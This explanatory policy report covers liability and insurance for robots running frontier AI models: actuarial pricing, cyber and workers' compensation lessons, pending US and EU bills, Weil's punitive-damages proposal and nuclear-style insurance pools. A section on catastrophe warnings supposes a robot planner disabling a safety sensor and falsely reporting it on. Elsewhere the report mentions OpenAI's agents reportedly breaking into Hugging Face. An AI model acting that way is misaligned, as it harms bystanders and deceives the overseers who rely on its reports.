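Insurers also have to decide what to charge when an automated car moves to a new city, which is the subject of *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. Credibility weighting is an old actuarial method for combining a customer's own record with the average for a wider group:

Estimated claims = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

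Z, the weight an insurer gives the customer's own record, lies between 0 and 1 and rises as that record becomes longer and more relevant. Suppose a robotaxi has had one claim per 10 million miles in Phoenix, and human drivers average ten. An insurer that gave the Phoenix record a weight of 0.9 and the human average the remaining 0.1 would expect 1.9 claims per 10 million miles there. If it gave the same record a weight of only 0.3 for a snowy city, it would expect 7.3. A robot insurer could use this method after a model update. It would keep some of the old model's discount and restore the rest as evidence about the new model came in.

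The law already requires many companies running automated cars to be able to pay some compensation. According to PYMNTS, 38 US states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. An ordinary Californian driver needs only $60,000 of injury cover per accident. California's $5 million minimum would pay for one $3 million injury in full, but not two.

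These rules help most with small companies that could otherwise go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. They do less for safety. A rich company like Alphabet can already pay, and a small one with a fixed premium may become less careful once it is insured, as Cohen and Dehejia found with drivers. An insurance minimum gives companies a reason to be careful only if the insurer adjusts the premium or requires precautions.

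Waymo will buy both fleet insurance and product liability insurance from Allianz Partners for its launches in London and Munich. An insurer that provides both policies has less reason to argue over whether the software or its operation caused a crash. Allianz Partners would pay in either case, so any safety information Waymo is willing to share is also useful to it.

### Why cyber insurance did less

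Cyber insurance is the main counterexample to the idea that insurers will make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the sceptics mentioned above, and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that liability and insurance had done little to improve cybersecurity, and that there was no good reason to expect them to work better for AI.

Liability was weak to begin with. Victims of data theft often can't show what it cost them, so their lawsuits may fail or settle for small amounts. Software companies, like today's model developers, disclaim most responsibility in their terms. So s in the formula above was low for companies whose code was flawed.

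Insurers then found it hard to tell careful customers from careless ones. Many relied on questionnaires, which customers can fill in wrongly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had misstated how it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Travelers discovered this only after hackers attacked the customer. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that proper checks would have needed technical experts and, in many cases, intrusive access to customers' systems.

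Lawsuits also made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods described in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) how companies often let their lawyers direct the investigation after a breach, because this can keep the findings out of court. Lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a report, so the insurer had none to use in advising other customers. A robot maker might handle a serious injury the same way, especially if a replay of the accident would show that its update was to blame.

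Some of the evidence is encouraging. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers raised their prices and began to require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. EconoFact also notes that insurers could make better recommendations as data improved. But regulators became more active in the same period, after an attack on a major US oil pipeline, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from insurance.

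CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers "discipline risk rather than merely price it". It thinks AI insurers could do better with the right tools. CSIS also says that cyber insurers determined what corporate security looked like in practice, which is slightly at odds with its claim that they couldn't discipline risk. Both claims may be partly true, because an insurer can get every customer to buy a security product without knowing whether they have set it up properly.

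Robots should be easier to insure than computer networks in some ways. A broken leg is much easier to prove than the harm from a leaked password, and an inspector can measure how hard a robot arm hits a test rig. Hackers also change their methods when companies improve their defences, whereas people walking near a robot aren't trying to cause an accident. However, the robot's model can change every few months, and robot insurers today lack loss data and a way to check the model, which is much the same position cyber insurers were in. CSIS's reply explains well what went wrong with cyber insurance but does not yet give robot insurers a way to avoid the same problems.

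### Do injury-rated premiums prevent injuries at work?

Workers' compensation is a better place to look for an effect of insurance prices on safety, because American insurers have long adjusted these premiums for past injuries, a method called experience rating. The insurer usually compares about three years of an employer's losses with the average for similar businesses, and multiplies the standard premium by the result. If two warehouses each have a standard premium of $200,000 a year, one with a multiplier of 1.25 pays $250,000, and a safer one with a multiplier of 0.85 pays $170,000, which is $80,000 less.

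In work published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American workplaces would have roughly a fifth to a third more deaths without workers' compensation. Deaths are useful for such studies because employers can rarely hide them. They had to infer what would happen without the system from differences in how generous its benefits were. Their estimate covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tying an employer's premium to its own injuries.

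Comparing large and small employers comes closer to doing that. A large employer's premium closely follows its own record, while a small one has so few injuries that the insurer mostly charges it the average rate. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985), John Ruser found that when states made benefits more generous, reported injuries tended to rise, perhaps because more workers claimed, but they rose less at large employers. We would expect this if large employers tried harder to prevent injuries or claims because their premiums depended more on their own records.

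Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed the research in 2007 and found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that penalties from safety inspectors do. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) later measured the effect of inspections more reliably than any study has measured the effect of experience rating, because California's safety agency had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. They found that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones, and that the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

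The main difficulty is that an employer can also lower its premium by getting workers to claim less. If reported injuries fall from 20 to 16 a year, the workplace may be safer, or four injured workers may have kept quiet or had their claims disputed. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon (2002) surveyed firms in Quebec and found that those with more at stake from experience rating put more effort both into safety and into managing and contesting claims. Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff (2008) compared separate sets of injury records in six American states and found that many injuries were missing from the official figures. These gaps make a fall in reported injuries less reliable evidence that work has become safer, though the study doesn't show that premiums caused them.

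Robots could make some of this better, because their cameras and logs may record injuries that workers don't report. But if premiums were based on near misses, and the maker's own software decided what counted as one, the maker could reduce its premium by making the detector less sensitive. An insurer would need the raw data, or at least a detector that the maker couldn't adjust.

Experience rating, which bases a firm's premiums on its past claims, would have little effect on small deployers, because a warehouse with ten robots has too few injuries for its record to show how safe it is. It would work better for a robot maker with thousands of robots, or for the developer of a model that many makers use.

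### When the mechanism works

Liability and insurance have the best chance of improving safety under these conditions:

- The company that can prevent the injury expects to pay most of its cost, and has enough money or insurance to do so.
- Injured people can identify that company and prove what happened.
- Injuries are common enough, and similar enough over time, for past records to predict future costs.
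- The insurer can check precautions for itself, and gives customers a lower price or better terms for taking them.
- Someone other than the insured company can count the injuries.
- The people using the product still bear enough of the cost to be careful themselves.

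## What would put more responsibility on frontier developers?

A frontier developer that licenses a robot model can use contracts to pass most of the cost of an injury back to the robot's maker. Lawmakers, academics and campaigners have proposed ways to change this, usually with chatbots, hacking or large catastrophes in mind. None of the proposals in this table was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What triggers payment | Would it cover the crate accident? |
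|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill on product liability | The developer, along with distributors and deployers that contributed | A defective frontier model causes harm | Probably |
| Model bill on catastrophes | Frontier developers only | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, $1 billion of property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | Not by itself |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | A defective AI system, a poor warning or a broken promise | Probably |
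| New EU liability law | Undecided, as nobody has drafted it | Undecided | The driver can already sue the developer |
| Punitive damages for near-catastrophes | The developer | An injury that reveals a risk of catastrophe | Probably not |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer, then the industry, then the government | The developer is legally liable | Only if other law makes the developer liable |

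### Treating the model as a product

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill, a text that state legislatures can copy. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its bill, published in July, would make every frontier model a product and the model's developer its manufacturer. The driver in the warehouse example would still have to prove a defect under the state's usual rules, but several provisions would help:

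- The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.
- The court would consider whether the developer retested the model after changing it, and whether people could realistically have stopped it in time.
- The developer would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and the court could draw conclusions against it if any were missing.

The bill's contract provisions would probably matter most for robots. Today, a developer that owes the driver $900,000 may be able to make the robot maker reimburse it. The bill would void that indemnity, so the developer would have to pay the $900,000 itself. It would also void contract terms that limit claims under the Act, and let a company that has paid the driver recover a fair share from the other responsible companies. A maker that had paid the full $3 million could then probably recover $900,000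 from OpenAI, even if its fees to OpenAI that year were only $200,000.

Under the bill, distributors and deployers whose conduct contributed to the harm would be jointly liable with the developer. The driver might therefore collect the whole sum from the warehouse, which could then seek the other liable companies' shares.

#### Would a robot model reach 10²⁶ operations?

The institute's own summary, Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes the covered models as general-purpose systems trained with 10²⁶ operations. A typical VLA would fall far short of that. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the number of tokens (small pieces of training data). With invented but plausible sizes:

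- A VLA with 5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.
- A general model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token, trained on 40 trillion tokens, needs 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over it.

A VLA built from a large general model would therefore reach the threshold only if the law also counted the general model's training. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, counts both the original training and later modifications.

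However, the text of the institute's bill differs from its summary. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has conducted a training run above 10²⁶ operations *or* if it controls a frontier model, and the definition of a frontier model does not mention computing power. The model must work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be able to cause death or serious injury if it ran without meaningful human control. Google DeepMind's ER 2 planner seems to qualify easily. A VLA that follows spoken instructions is a less clear case, but its developer would struggle to claim the exemption for models that do a single, well-defined task.

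Read literally, the bill would therefore also cover a start-up that trains its own VLA on a modest budget, although the summary says start-ups are exempt. To cover only the largest companies, a state would have to change that "or" to "and".

Adapting the model would rarely free its original developer from liability. The developer would have to prove that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the injury. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) does not qualify as such a change. Nvidia would probably remain a manufacturer of adapted versions of GR00T, because it publishes the model for robot makers to train further.

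#### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a companion bill, removes the need to prove a defect but applies only to very large harms. A single event can meet the thresholds for deaths and injuries, as can the combined harm from a developer's models over 12 months. The bill covers only developers that have both conducted a training run above 10²⁶ operations and control a frontier model, which leaves out most robot makers.

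One broken leg would not trigger this law, but many robot injuries together could. At the middle rate used earlier, 0.0004 serious injuries per robot per year, a developer would reach the threshold of 500 in a year with 1.25 million robots. If a broken finger counted as a "substantial physical injury", 25,000 robots would be enough. A faulty update that seriously injured 100 people a day, the worst case described earlier, would reach the threshold in five days. The law would therefore give the developer another strong reason to withdraw the update on the first day.

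### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* cites the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots as the clearest reason for the bill.

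According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, an injured person could sue a developer that designed its system carelessly, failed to warn people properly, broke an explicit promise about the system, or sold it in a dangerous state. A breach of safety law would count as a defect, and in some cases a jury could infer a defect from the accident itself. These rules would help the driver, but the robot was safe when the maker sold it and became dangerous only after the update. The driver would therefore have to rely on careless design unless a court treated the update as part of what the developer sold.

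PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* explains that deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The warehouse did neither, so the driver would still have to sue it under state law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which would presumably restrict terms like OpenAI's cap on damages. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the Act would override state law only where the two conflicted.

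The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, but it was still in the Judiciary Committee in June. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. Hawley could reintroduce it, but Durbin is retiring.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 are less developed or narrower. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The act could help the driver, who is a third party, if its final text covers physical injuries from robots. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed civil and criminal liability for the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their proposal might apply if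 an AI agent broke into a warehouse's systems and took over its robots, but it would not cover a misread instruction.

### Could Washington block state laws?

States write most American liability law, so how much responsibility developers bear depends heavily on whether federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that pre-empts state AI laws in general, so ordinary product liability claims against a model developer can go ahead.

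The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes three steps. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules.

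None of these steps cancels a state law unless a court or Congress agrees. Colorado replaced its Act in May before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. Informal pressure can work faster. A Utah bill on frontier AI failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The most important pending bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Generally applicable state laws would survive, so the driver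 could still sue the developer for negligence or a defective product.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is harder to classify. It targets AI developers, so it isn't generally applicable, but compensation for injuries is not one of the three areas. A developer might challenge the bill's record-keeping duties but not its liability rules. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously should be safe, since it does not tell developers how to build or report on their models.

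In November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override more protective state laws. The bill will lapse in January like the others, but Democrats will then control the House, so her version is more likely to be reintroduced.

Broader pre-emption is still possible. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws and impose a "duty of care" on AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If that law also displaced state injury claims, developers could face less liability even though they were supervised more closely.

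### The dispute in the European Parliament

The parties that support European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 over a new AI liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists want to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be treated like phone charger manufacturers, which have to pay when a charger explodes. She wants the new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

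The phone charger comparison is mostly out of date for someone injured by a robot, because Directive 2024/2853 already treats software as a product and lets the injured person sue the model developer. A new law could do more for claims against the warehouse, which still depend on ordinary national fault rules, and for injuries during trials of a model that no company has yet put on the market.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has also floated a liability framework, according to Politico's report on the debate, which Stanciuc cites. He raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His support is notable because few companies ask for more liability. As reported, though, the proposal is limited to cyberattacks, so it would not help the driver in the crate accident.

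Only the European Commission can formally propose EU laws, and it seems unlikely to propose more responsibility for frontier developers soon. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Some members of the European Parliament outside the left disagree with her, including Axel Voss, a German conservative.

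### Damages for catastrophes that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, focuses on harm too large for any developer to pay for. An AI catastrophe might cost trillions of dollars, and the worst might leave no working courts, so the threat of ordinary damages does little to prevent such catastrophes.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. Courts would add punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. In simplified form, the sum would be:

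Punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × harm the developer could not pay for ÷ chance of a warning accident

Suppose a new model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm that nobody would pay for is $9.9 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $990 million. If the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, punitive damages of $9.9 billion for that accident would add $990 million to the developer's expected costs. The developer would then gain from any precaution that removed the danger for less than $990 million.

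A real accident has to happen and injure somebody who can sue. A near miss that harmed nobody would not be enough.

#### Could a robot accident be the warning?

In the crate accident, a court would have little basis for adding billions of dollars to the driver's $3 million. The model misread an instruction, and a system that sometimes confuses two instructions is not obviously on the way to causing a catastrophe.

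Frontier developers might bear more responsibility for an accident if the robot's planner had switched off a safety sensor because it slowed the work, and then reported that the sensor was on. That behaviour would be worrying in any system that runs on the same model, including one that manages a power grid or writes software. The case for holding the developer responsible would be stronger if a general model such as GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly than if the robot ran on a small vision-language-action model used nowhere else. Investigators would need the planner's records to tell deliberate evasion from an ordinary mistake.

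Weil's proposal has two serious problems. The first is that the award depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. The damages would be $9.9 billion if one expert's estimate of one in 10,000 were accepted, but $99 million if another's estimate of one in a million were accepted. The second is that the Constitution limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court usually keeps them below ten times the compensation, and $9.9 billion is 3,300 times the driver's. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the court also ruled out using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. A legislature could authorise Weil's damages, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

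### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has urged governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear operator has its own private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes to a shared pool, and the federal government is the backstop for losses beyond the pool.

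A July 2026 report cited by CSIS sketches how the AI industry might cover liability. Its 37 co-authors came from insurers, brokers and research groups, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer would be responsible for about the first $500 million, and an industry pool would add tens of billions.

Robot accidents would hardly ever reach the pool. Even the worst-case faulty update, with $300 million in awards, would fall within the $500 million first layer. For robots, the requirement to carry that first layer would matter more than the pool, since OpenAI's reported insurance is only $300 million. An outside insurer with $500 million at stake could demand tests before it covered a new model. But if the law let developers meet the requirement with a captive insurer, which they own, they would in effect be insuring themselves.

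A shared liability pool gives developers a reason to watch each other. If five developers shared a $15 billion pool equally, each could owe up to $3 billion for a catastrophe caused by another. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although regulators and the public were also pressing them to improve.

An insurance pool like the one for nuclear reactors would be harder to run for foundation models. The US has fewer than 100 power reactors, and an insurer can visit each one, see who runs it and estimate what the worst accident would cost. A foundation model may run in millions of places, and insurers may receive thousands of small claims from unrelated customers for the harm it causes. It would often be unclear whether those claims came from one event, and so whether the pool should pay.

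Supporters can answer that the companies that should buy insurance are easy to find, because only a few train the largest models, even if their users are everywhere. This argument is good for a general model behind many services but weaker for robots, because most humanoids come from companies that are not frontier developers, and a law limited to frontier developers would not cover them.

### CSIS's four recommendations

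CSIS wants insurance to encourage the use of AI as well as make it safer. It recommends preparing a backstop like the nuclear one but waiting for data on losses before deciding its size. The other three recommendations would do less to change who pays.

The first is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots have done with near misses since 1976, and a law would require reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The crate accident would probably fall under the voluntary part. Even so, the database could begin to supply the injury figures that robot insurers lack, provided companies also reported how many hours their robots worked.

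CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be and to require insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. It suggests considering an exception to these exclusions for bodily injury, which could preserve a warehouse's cover but would not make the developer pay.

The fourth recommendation could *reduce* what developers pay. Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards, and developers whose systems passed would get some protection in court. A Connecticut law sets up a voluntary pilot from July 2027, in which passing a check will count as evidence. An Ohio bill would go much further by presuming that a verified developer is not liable for harms in the verified category, unless the injured person had clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the verifier or concealed risks.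 Under that bill, if the developer in the warehouse example had passed a check that covered physical injuries, the driver's claim against it would almost certainly fail.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the rating agencies that approved bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that they could not own shares in the companies they check. This helps, but a verifier that depends on fees from a few large developers still has a reason to please them. (Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored CSIS's research.)

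### The case against more developer liability

Robots could prevent injuries as well as cause them, so a rule that slows their adoption might do harm. Suppose 1,000 robots injure 20 people a year but take over lifting that used to injure 40 workers a year. If stricter liability cut each robot's injury rate by a quarter but also halved the number of robots, robots would injure 7.5 people a year and lifting would injure 20. Total injuries would rise from 20 to 27.5 a year.

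Nobody knows the injury rate of real robots, so it is unclear whether they compare this well with human workers. The effect on customers also depends on the size of the liability. In the earlier example, making the developer pay 30% of the awards for serious injuries cost it $360 per robot per year, and the maker or its insurer would save the same amount. That seems unlikely to discourage many customers, but punitive damages of several billion dollars, or years of uncertainty about which law applies, could well do so.

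Developers also object to paying for uses they cannot see. Google does not know how wide the warehouse's aisle is or whether people walk through it, and it may never have heard of the robot's maker. Developers can argue that making them pay for every accident would be like making an engine supplier pay for every car crash. However, the product liability bills require a defect, and a developer can learn more about its customers if it has a reason to. Google DeepMind already limits its robot VLAs to selected partners. More liability would probably lead developers to restrict access further, which might improve safety but would make it harder for small robot makers to get good models.

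The objection is strongest for open models. A developer that gives its model away can't monitor users, withdraw a bad version or charge each robot maker for the risk. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would still make that developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Some companies would then release fewer models, leaving researchers and small robot makers with fewer to study and adapt. Robot makers might also switch to open models from companies in China, and American court judgments are hard to enforce against those companies. An exemption like the EU's for non-commercial open-source software would protect academics but might not protect a commercial developer such as Nvidia.

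Finally, existing law may already put enough responsibility on frontier developers. Sharkey quotes the California Supreme Court's view that a component supplier may be in the best position to ensure a product's safety, and concludes that developers of foundation models can already be liable as suppliers of defective components. She and Kenneth Abraham argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI were exaggerated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would let judges develop liability rules case by case. His draft statute, Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combines this with transparency rules and a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

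Letting courts develop the law case by case suits a technology that changes every few months, because a statute written around today's models may soon be out of date. The 10²⁶ threshold, for example, would miss a dangerous robot model that needed little computing power. Courts may well award the driver compensation without any new law. They are much less likely to stop a developer from using an indemnity to pass its share back to the robot maker, because judges usually enforce contracts between businesses. A new statute would make a clear difference on that point.
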